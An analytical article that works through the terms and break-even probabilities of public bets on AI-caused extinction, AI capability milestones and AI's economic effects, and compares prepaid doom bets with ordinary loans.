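Somebody who expects human extinction can bet on it if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can use the money while it is still useful, and repays it with a premium if people are alive at the deadline. If payment waited until the deadline and the pessimist were right, nobody would be left to pay or collect. Paying the pessimist first also answers Kokotajlo's objection that money will lose value after superintelligence. *Betting on bad futures* is an early description of the method by somebody whose colleagues had all refused to bet, even though they feared, apparently because of a film, that the world would end later that year.

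### Three bets on extinction

In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everybody. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan reproduces in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", regardless of who or what is in charge. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

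Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Grilo sent €10,000 directly to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Colbourn had told Grilo that AGI was up to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

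In 2026 Colbourn made another bet, with Caplan, who paid him $250 up front. Colbourn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan wrote that until then nobody else had tried to make Yudkowsky's bet with him, though Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan.

A prepaid bet works like a loan that extinction cancels. If the pessimist repays m times the original sum after n years, the yearly interest is

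m^(1/n) − 1.

All three bets double the money, so the interest rate depends only on the length of the wait. The last column of the table gives the lowest chance of extinction at which the pessimist should accept the bet, under assumptions explained below.

| Bet | Paid at once | Due if people survive | Wait | Yearly interest above inflation | Chance of extinction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
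| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | About 20% | About 40% |

Caplan describes the 2026 terms as the same as those of 2017, but the interest is nearly four times as high. He calls the new bet a much better deal for himself, but says pessimists should see it as a better deal for them, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. That would be a good reason for a pessimist to accept higher interest, but the increase is large. Somebody who gave extinction by 2030 a 20% chance should have taken the 2017 terms and should refuse the 2026 ones.

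### Two beliefs in one bet

None of these bets is simply about when superintelligence will arrive. The pessimist wins only if AI becomes powerful enough to kill everybody, does so, and finishes before the deadline. Ignoring any delay between the arrival of such an AI and extinction, the chance of winning is

P(superintelligence by the deadline) × P(extinction, given superintelligence).

Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving in time and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it does. Their chance of winning is 16%, so they should refuse Grilo's terms. Another person thinks it has only a 45% chance of arriving in time but a 90% chance of causing extinction if it does. Their chance of winning is just over 40%, so they could accept, even though their median forecast for superintelligence is later.

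Yudkowsky's terms make the bet even harder for a pessimist to win, because the optimist wins if people survive under AI control. Kokotajlo fears a loss of control more than extinction over the next couple of years. A pessimist who took Yudkowsky's side could be right about both the date of superintelligence and the loss of control, and still owe Caplan $200.

### How likely extinction has to be

Let d be the pessimist's probability of extinction before the deadline, and r the yearly return, after inflation, that they use to compare money now with money later. Each euro received now is worth (1 + r)^n euros at the deadline. The pessimist has to pay m euros for it, but only if people survive. The bet is worthwhile if

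(1 − d) × m < (1 + r)^n,

or

d > 1 − (1 + r)^n / m.

At 5% a year, €10,000 grows to about €11,960 over the 3.67 years of Colbourn's bet with Grilo. Colbourn's expected repayment is less than that only if the chance of survival is below 59.8%, and so the chance of extinction is above 40%. Grilo's own 60% requirement comes from the same calculation, made from his side of the bet. Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%, which made his expected repayment €10,000. On these assumptions the bet was slightly favourable to him, because €10,000 in 2024 was worth more to him than €10,000 in 2028.

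Being paid first helps the pessimist only if they spend the money. A pessimist who puts Grilo's €10,000 in an index fund has about €11,960 at the deadline and owes €20,000 if people survive. The fund is useless if people don't survive, so the bet loses money in every outcome where money matters, however likely extinction is.

Few of the best-known estimates of the danger are high enough to justify a bet on terms like Colbourn's. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about 20% for Elon Musk, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, not necessarily extinction. None of these estimates has a deadline, and only the risk before 2028 or 2030 counts towards winning the bet.

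Even a very high estimate of extinction risk can fall short of what a bet requires when the risk is spread over many years. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives extinction a 99.9% probability over the next century unless humanity changes course, while Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives it more than 50% within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 99.9% over a century and 50% over a decade both work out to about 6.7% a year. That is 22% over 3.67 years, about half of what Colbourn's terms require. Both men may well think the danger is greater in the next few years than later, but their published figures don't show how the risk changes from year to year.

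### Why a cheaper loan is better

Extinction would cancel an ordinary loan as well as a bet. Suppose a bank will lend the pessimist €10,000 until January 2028 at 10% above inflation, which gives them as much to spend now as the bet would. If everybody dies, the pessimist repays nothing in either case. If people survive, the pessimist owes the bank about €14,200, rather than the €20,000 they would owe Grilo. The loan is therefore better than the bet at any probability of extinction short of certainty.

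| Yearly interest above inflation | Owed on €10,000 after 3.67 years | Chance of extinction above which borrowing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €14,200 | 16% |
| 15% | €16,700 | 28% |
| 21% (the bet) | €20,000 | 40% |

Banks quote interest rates without adjusting for inflation, so with inflation at 3%, Grilo's terms are equivalent to an ordinary loan at about 24%. In the comments on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman told Colbourn that the bet was a bad one given Colbourn's own views, since he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 after four years.

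Kokotajlo prefers a loan to a prepaid bet for the same reason. In *How can I bet on short timelines?* he added that he wasn't short of money. He wanted capable people to work on the problem, so he suggested a trade in labour. For five years they would act as if his timelines were right, and after that he would act as if theirs were.

The argument for a loan assumes that pessimists can borrow on terms similar to the bet's, which they may find hard. Most personal loans require monthly payments. On an ordinary loan of €10,000 at 10% over 3.67 years, a borrower would have paid back about €6,000 by the halfway point, and extinction then would cancel only the rest. The bet requires no payment until it ends, which is valuable to somebody who expects extinction first. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky's terms were reasonable. Few banks would make an unsecured 13-year loan at 5.5% above inflation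 with nothing due until the end.

The other condition is that somebody must be willing to lend. Andy Jones, answering Kokotajlo, pointed out that most lenders offer little more than the value of the collateral a borrower can put up. Businesses with risky plans sell shares instead, which give investors part of the gains. Jones thought the nearest equivalent for somebody trying to prevent a disaster was a charitable grant. A pessimist with a convincing plan should apply for one before considering a loan or a bet, because nobody has to repay a grant.

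### Colbourn's reasons

Colbourn had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral if the lending service failed. Stein-Perlman also suggested that an investor could sell half of a portfolio and use borrowed money to keep the same amount invested. Colbourn replied that a 50% fall in prices would then force a sale.

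He expected his investments, which were mostly risky, to more than double if humanity survived. Without the bet, he would have had to sell some of them to donate €10,000. If he was right, keeping them would cover his whole debt to Grilo. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same sum in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster.

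These are reasons to want money early, but they don't explain why Colbourn chose the bet over a crypto-backed loan at half the interest. He said he mainly wanted to show that he was serious, and to challenge people who dismissed the danger to risk something too. If people survive, the bet will have cost him about €5,800 more than borrowing at 10% above inflation. He gave survival a 50% chance, so the expected cost of the publicity was about €2,900.

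Some readers thought this made the bet useless as evidence. One called it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes the attention will make up for it. The reader's extreme example was Balaji Srinivasan's lost bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. The criticism is fair if the bet is used to infer Colbourn's exact probability, since nobody can tell how much he valued the attention. But few people would pay thousands of euros to advertise a belief they didn't hold, so the bet is still good evidence that he was sincere.

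Several readers offered to bet against Colbourn too, for amounts from $100 to six figures. Nobody clearly offered to join him on the pessimistic side. With these optimists competing, he could probably have bargained for a repayment well below double. He was more interested in betting against somebody who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, because he thought a bet with a person who already took the risk seriously was a weaker signal.

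### Whether sincere pessimists would borrow heavily

Caplan put his challenge to pessimists more bluntly in *AGI Doom AMA*, where he proposed, partly as a joke, that they max out every credit card they can get. The forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that an investor who expects superintelligence soon should spend more now rather than tie money up in a bet until the money loses its value.

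How much more someone should spend early depends on how likely they think extinction is. Assume, as before, that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, and that someone has $200,000 to spend over two decades, ignoring interest. If they are certain to live through both, they should spend half in each. If they see a 50% chance of extinction at the end of the first, they should spend $133,000 before it and keep $67,000 in case they survive. At 90%, they should spend $182,000 and keep $18,000. At 50%, then, they should spend a third more than usual in the first decade, which is noticeable but far from reckless. Someone still earning can do this without a loan, by saving less.

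Soares has done roughly this. Mint reports that he hasn't paid into his pension since leaving Google about ten years ago. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety group Evitable and puts the chance of extinction above 50%, has gone further. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that he has turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry, has decided not to have children and spends no time planning his pension. Caplan's test would not detect these choices, because neither man needs to borrow.

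Other pessimists still save for the future. Yampolskiy saves as much as he can, because even a 0.1% chance of survival leaves some chance of being poor. His case for saving is stronger than that, since the 0.1% is for surviving a whole century. If the risk is constant, his estimate implies about a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years. Mowshowitz, who gives catastrophe or extinction a probability of about 70% in his lifetime, also plans for retirement. He argues in *AI*, on thezvi, that a normal future could still happen, and that being ready for one matters to people's state of mind today. Adam Gleave, whose research group FAR.AI works on AI safety, saves more than he used to because he fears that AI will leave him unable to earn a living. He puts the risk of catastrophe or extinction in the next few years at only 5%, so for him losing his income is the more likely problem.

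*You can't really bet on doom* adds that a pessimist can be right about the danger but wrong about the year. Somebody who borrows until 2030 and sees the disaster come in 2032 has to repay the debt and still dies. It also notes that odd financial behaviour makes a person less persuasive to officials and donors, which matters to anybody who hopes to prevent the disaster. People with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs and moderate shifts in giving and investing, so ordinary financial habits are weak evidence that somebody who claims to fear AI is insincere.

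Lenders and optimists also have reasons to hold back. A reader of Grilo's post observed that somebody nearly certain of doom might sensibly spend everything and worry about the debt only if the world survived. Lending to such a pessimist is riskier the more sincere they are. Colbourn rejected this attitude, comparing it to the short-term selfishness he blames for the danger from AI. He was prepared to rely on his reputation, which he valued at more than the amounts he was betting, but he accepted that strangers wouldn't rely on it.

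He looked for stronger guarantees and found problems with each. Somebody had told him that a contract with his house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable, and an escrow agent would have to be trustworthy. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would require collateral worth much more than the debt, in case prices fell.

Collateral also removes the benefit of these bets for the most convinced pessimists. Yudkowsky argued in the comments that Colbourn would gain nothing financially if he had to set aside the repayment. Setting aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 leaves less to spend than spending the €20,000. Colbourn answered that he meant to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, because he gave humanity an even chance of lasting more than five years. That is reasonable at those odds, but someone 99% sure that humanity won't last that long has little reason to keep anything.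 So secured borrowing suits moderate pessimists best. Extreme pessimists, whom Caplan's argument fits best, can borrow only from somebody who trusts them.

So Caplan's test is unfair even to someone nearly certain of extinction, unless they can get cheap unsecured credit and want more money for themselves or their cause.

### A counter-offer about engineers

When Grilo repeated his offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, Ryan, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the amount was perhaps too small to be worth the trouble and proposed different terms. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately, and Ryan would send back $75,000 if AI couldn't automate the job of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, as the job stood in 2025. Ryan had chosen a milestone that he hoped would come before it was too late for people to intervene.

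Ryan reached $75,000 by adding a 20% premium and 4.5% annual interest for five and a half years, which together come to about 7.7% a year. Assuming he could also earn 4.5% elsewhere, the bet is worthwhile for him if he thinks that automation has more than about a 15% chance of happening.

A bank loan can replace a bet on extinction more easily than it can replace this one. If AI automates engineering and everybody lives, Ryan would still have to repay a loan, possibly after losing his income, but he would owe Grilo nothing. Prepayment is therefore more useful in a bet on a milestone that people survive than in a bet on extinction. Such a bet also tests a forecast about AI without requiring anyone to believe in disaster.

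Grilo declined. The sum was a large part of his savings, and although he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, he doubted whether explosive growth would follow. He also wanted more than 4.5%, because he expected shares to return perhaps 10% a year. At that rate $50,000 would grow to about $84,500, so he would have done better in the stock market even if he had been certain to win the bet.

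### What a small stake can show

The two bets with Caplan are too small to be much evidence of anybody's probability. If Colbourn loses the $250 bet, he will be about $200 worse off than if he had borrowed the money at 5% above inflation. Someone who enjoys the argument, or wants attention for a cause, might pay that much even if their probability were well below 40%. Yudkowsky may have made the $100 bet just to have Caplan say, as the terms required, that Yudkowsky didn't want the world destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

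Like larger bets, they still set a date and a rule for deciding who was right. Colbourn's €10,000 bet will be the first of the three to come due. The chance that people will be alive in January 2028 is about 50% on his view and almost 100% on Grilo's, so if they are alive, the odds should shift towards Grilo by a factor of two. Their survival will be much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because anyone who expected it by then but thought people would survive it would have made the same prediction as Grilo.

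## Bets on lesser AI milestones, and how they have turned out

Bets on milestones AI should reach before superintelligence are much simpler to arrange than bets on superintelligence itself. The winner can still collect and spend the money, so the ordinary break-even probability is a fair guide to who should accept. People have made such bets since at least 2002. In those that ended before their deadline, the person who doubted AI conceded.

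### Seven milestones for 2026 or 2030

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this greatly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one would happen by a deadline. Anyone who disagreed could bet at even odds with a deadline of January 1, 2026, or give them 3-to-1 odds with a deadline of January 1, 2030. Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked by how poor most of the choices were.

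| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend already pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A company trains a model with more than 10^30 operations, or with $1 billion worth of hardware at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in about 3.5 years |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps |
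| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than experts had said |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still a hard milestone |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

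Two people accepted. Tomás B., a reader, staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, so he needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline, so he needed a 75% chance. When somebody suggested that the doubters should pay first, as Caplan had with Yudkowsky, the reply was that the bet was only on frightening progress towards runaway self-improvement, not on runaway self-improvement itself.

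Other readers didn't see how the offer answered the post. Its author had given a 30% chance to dangerous AI, and someone could agree with that and still think two of these milestones were less than 75% likely by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anybody who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. He was right, but this also meant he could lose the bet without AGI being close.

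The bet was easier still because any two of the seven milestones were enough. If the milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance of happening by the deadline, the chance of at least two would be about 50%. At 34% each, it would be about 75%.

Barnett said early on that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at his odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Then an AI did far better on MATH than any had before, and he looked at the problems properly for the first time. He also noticed that the previous record, 6.9%, belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly his break-even figures. He conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23, two years before the first deadline and six before the second. *Hurtling through 2026* notes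 that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

One reader argued that Barnett, who lost the best-known bet against short timelines, should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that it depended on what people meant by AGI. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second date was still more than 20 years away because he thought war, regulation and other obstacles could delay the effects of impressive software on the world.

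Only two people took terms this good, which is also odd. A reader wondered whether people with short timelines believed what they were saying. Barnett thought most of them had never looked closely at the benchmarks, and he hadn't either. The return was also unattractive, at about 3.8% a year for somebody who set aside $1,500 until 2030 to win $500. Another reader pointed out that an index fund should do better.

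### Daniel Litt and the *Annals of Mathematics*

Besiroglu took the other side in his next bet. By March 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI. He argued on X with Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who thought people were exaggerating what AI could do. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750 that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals, was publishing in 2025. At those stakes, Besiroglu would break even on average if he had a 25% chance of winning.

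Litt had said that AI would probably do high-quality research within a couple of decades. If that means a median of 20 years and a constant yearly chance, the probability of it happening within five years is 16%, so he had good reason to offer those odds.

The terms appear in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), a question on the prediction market Manifold. The AI had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 worth of computing per paper. Besiroglu said that one extraordinary result, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis on its own, would also count. Litt was the judge despite an apparent conflict of interest, but he said he would give Besiroglu the win if the outcome was unclear.

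In February 2026 Litt wrote that he expected to lose, and admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. Litt conceded a few days after that, in early August, three and a half years before the deadline. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find OpenAI's solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, although that excludes the problems on which the model failed.

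Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, got an older model to solve half of the problems within a day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, then mocked the announcement. His criticism is fair in that OpenAI had not tested its older models on the same problems. But Alpöge's result counts in Besiroglu's favour in Litt's bet, because the terms required an ability that AI could show repeatedly, and two companies' models had now shown it.

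Litt conceded the bet before AI had met its terms, telling Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* in August that it hadn't happened yet but would very soon. The ten problems came mostly from geometry, group theory, combinatorics and computer science, not number theory. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models were doing excellent work in only a small part of mathematics. He still thought they lacked many of the skills human mathematicians use, but they had turned out not to need those skills because they knew so much and were so far ahead of people in other ways.

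The exception for the Riemann hypothesis came up within four months. On November 20 Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he led Claude to the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then far outpaced him. Strictly, the AI had the kind of guidance that the terms ruled out. If Litt hadn't already conceded, he would have had to decide how much that mattered, and by his own rule a doubtful case would have gone to Besiroglu.

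### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice unless AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage, the optimist, is therefore giving odds of 10 to 1. He needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%. The two men warn readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacks confidence.

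Both men have promised to donate their stakes, and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. This doesn't change the break-even figures, because Brundage still gets to direct an extra $2,000 if he wins and loses his say over $20,000 if he loses.

A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide. An AI can pass a task nobody has tried it on, if it could have done the task with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. It can be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be ten completely separate systems. The judges haven't ruled on anything yet, so the middle column below is an estimate.

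| Task | Met by December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists | Unclear | Depends on how the judges test it |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably | AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without making anything up | Unclear | Depends on how often AI may slip |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Probably not | Even Erdil's forecast about Steam games is for 2027 |
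| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear | Depends on how often AI may slip |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for somebody who isn't an expert | Close | AI often completes huge software tasks if the results are easy to check |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no help | Probably not | No clear example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | Probably not | No clear example |
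| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no help | Arguable | The mathematics of 2026 |
| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Probably | AI has done this for very difficult new proofs |

At the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, AI could perhaps manage the novel but couldn't do as many as four of the tasks. AI has since come much closer to doing the coding task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes this progress, but "often" is weaker than "reliably", and a customer who isn't a programmer can't easily check the result.

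The evidence is best for the last task, which Marcus and Brundage later narrowed to correctly converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI's model converted all ten of its August arguments, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports. These were the models' own arguments rather than other people's papers, but converting someone else's shorter proof is unlikely to be harder. The discovery task is more doubtful, because a judge could object that Alpöge helped or that solving a famous problem doesn't by itself overturn a paradigm.

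Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If it can write neither the book nor the screenplay, it has to do all eight of the others. Even if each of those were 90% likely and they were independent, his chance of winning would be 43%. At 10 to 1, he needs a 91% chance to break even, which would require each task to be almost 99% likely. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. That may be too low now, because AI has advanced a lot since then, especially in mathematics and coding, but the bet still looks bad for him. One of the first commenters told Marcus that he had got a good deal, because the books, screenplays and discoveries are closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

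### The Turing test wager of 2002

The oldest of these bets is also the one whose result depends most on procedure. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. If each man put in half, each needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on average.

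To win the bet for Kurzweil, a machine has to pass a test held by the Long Now Foundation, which runs the wager, under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Fooling people in everyday conversation isn't enough. A committee sets the procedure, and judges interview people and machines by text and then vote. In 2014, the organizers of another test announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed, but Kurzweil read its answers and found them lacking. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) says he expected many more dubious claims before a real pass.

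The wager was still open in December 2026. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. That October, forecasters put the chance of a yes at 85% on a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Some of the doubt must be about whether anyone will arrange the test in time, and whether an AI can fool judges who know which questions trip up a chatbot.

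### Bets on unemployment and revenue

Vasco Grilo couldn't find anybody to take his bet on superintelligence, but on May 19, 2025, he agreed to a bet on US unemployment with David Manheim, a superforecaster. If the monthly unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organization Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one Grilo chooses. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, puts his own break-even probability of winning at two-thirds, which makes Manheim's one-third.

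The bet uses the average for the whole year, so a late surge may not be enough. If unemployment rose steadily from 4.5% in January to 11% in December, the average would be 7.75% and Manheim would lose.

Manheim's reasons were only partly about AI. He was also pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely, so his winning may be only weak evidence about automation. He considered the odds close to fair and made the bet mostly to put his views on record. He added that the money would be worth more to him if he was right, which is the reverse of Kokotajlo's problem. If a dollar is worth 25% more to him in a recession, his break-even probability falls from 33% to 29%.

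A commenter, Dan Keys, thought people shouldn't accept odds they consider merely fair, because onlookers learn more from a bet when each side expects a clear profit. Thomas Kwa agreed and thought Manheim should have held out for 3 to 1, since Grilo was willing to give 2 to 1 even for 2029, when AI would have had two more years to affect jobs. The bet was still open in December 2026, and depends on what happens in 2027.

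A larger bet was about to end. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a forum writer called Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. His opponent was also named Marcus but is not Gary Marcus. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
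- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt needed a 17% chance of winning to break even and thought he had about 25%. In 2026 a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that both AI companies had already passed the thresholds for both years, so two of the conditions could no longer be met and Remmelt was bound to lose. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 was over ten times the threshold.

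### Offers without an agreement

Some of the most widely discussed "AI bets" were only offers. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander to bet on whether the US economy would still be normal on February 14, 2029. He offered to stake $5,000, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. If Alexander had matched it, each would have needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that journalists accept wild predictions about AI without evidence. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as saying that he used economic statistics because people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

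deBoer's idea of normal was generous to himself in some ways. Among the conditions listed in zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, unemployment could be as high as 18%, and the economy could be up to 35% larger than in February 2026. That allows growth of 10.5% a year for three years, which would astonish most economists. The stock market could more than triple.

But deBoer would have won only if all 17 conditions held, so Alexander would have needed only one to fail. The riskiest condition was that no occupational category in the official statistics would lose half of its jobs. Traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* gave it a 71% chance, and gave four others 78%, 85%, 85% and 86%. If those five conditions were independent, the chance of them all holding would be only 34%. Yet traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win* gave all 17 a 61% chance of holding. Both estimates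 can be right if the conditions tend to fail together, as they would if AI or a depression upended the whole economy. A depression would also have won Alexander the bet, even if AI had played no part.

Alexander didn't accept. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) says he balked at the terms. Refusing fits his published forecasts, because he expects a long delay between AI that can do office work and AI that does it. When he published them in June, a reader on Astral Codex Ten offered him 3 to 1 that employment in knowledge work wouldn't start to collapse by the end of 2027, reasoning that he gave AGI a 25% chance by then. Others replied that this ignored the delay. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a delay of under three years. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI is doing half of all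 knowledge work by 2030.

Samo Burja, an analyst who writes about institutions, said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI arriving in 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. Helm-Burger, who had earlier taken the 2030 bet, responded in *A bet for Samo Burja* by offering to stake $1,000 against $100 that it would arrive within five. He suggested settling the bet with Metaculus's question on general AI, which also requires advanced robotics. To break even, Helm-Burger would have needed a 91% chance of winning, and Burja a 9% chance. The odds strongly favored Burja on his stated view, but he isn't known to have accepted. He may not have seen the offer, or may not have thought $1,000 worth the trouble.

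Kwa also turned down a bet on economic effects. He had given a more than 25% chance that global energy use would rise by a quarter within a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to stake $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, so Kwa would break even if the probability was 25%. Kwa thought the bet slightly favourable but declined, saying he wasn't the best person to bet on short timelines.

Lists of agreed bets leave out offers that were never accepted, including two made to Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to a bet over his expectations for AGI, and he never answered. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus reports that an investor was ready to raise the bet against this to $10 million. Musk didn't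 take that offer either. If he had, an optimist would have lost by far the largest AI bet ever made.

### Capabilities and economic effects

The agreed bets, including Kokotajlo's small one with Diego Basch, compare as follows. The break-even figure is for the person who expects the event.

| Agreed | Event and deadline | Expects it | Doubts it | Break-even | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
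| 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Kurzweil | Kapor ($20,000 in total) | 50% if the stakes are equal | Open |
| 2022 | Two of seven milestones by January 1, 2026 | Tomás B., $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 50% | Doubters conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 | Two of the same milestones by January 1, 2030 | Helm-Burger, $1,500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 75% | Doubters conceded in 2023 |
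| December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage, $20,000 | Marcus, $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| March 2025 | AI can write *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030 | Besiroglu, $250 | Litt, $750 | 25% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| 2025 | A superhuman coder by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo's group, $100 | Basch, $100 | 50% | Open |
| May 2025 | US unemployment averages over 8% in 2027 | Manheim, $1,000 | Grilo, $2,000 | 33% | Open |
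| 2025 | The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | Remmelt, $5,000 | His opponent, $25,000 | 17% | Remmelt can no longer win |

The people who doubted AI lost all three capability bets that have ended. There is much less evidence on economic effects. Remmelt's bet shows that customers are willing to pay for AI, which is an economic effect of a kind, but no bet on mass unemployment or explosive growth has come due.

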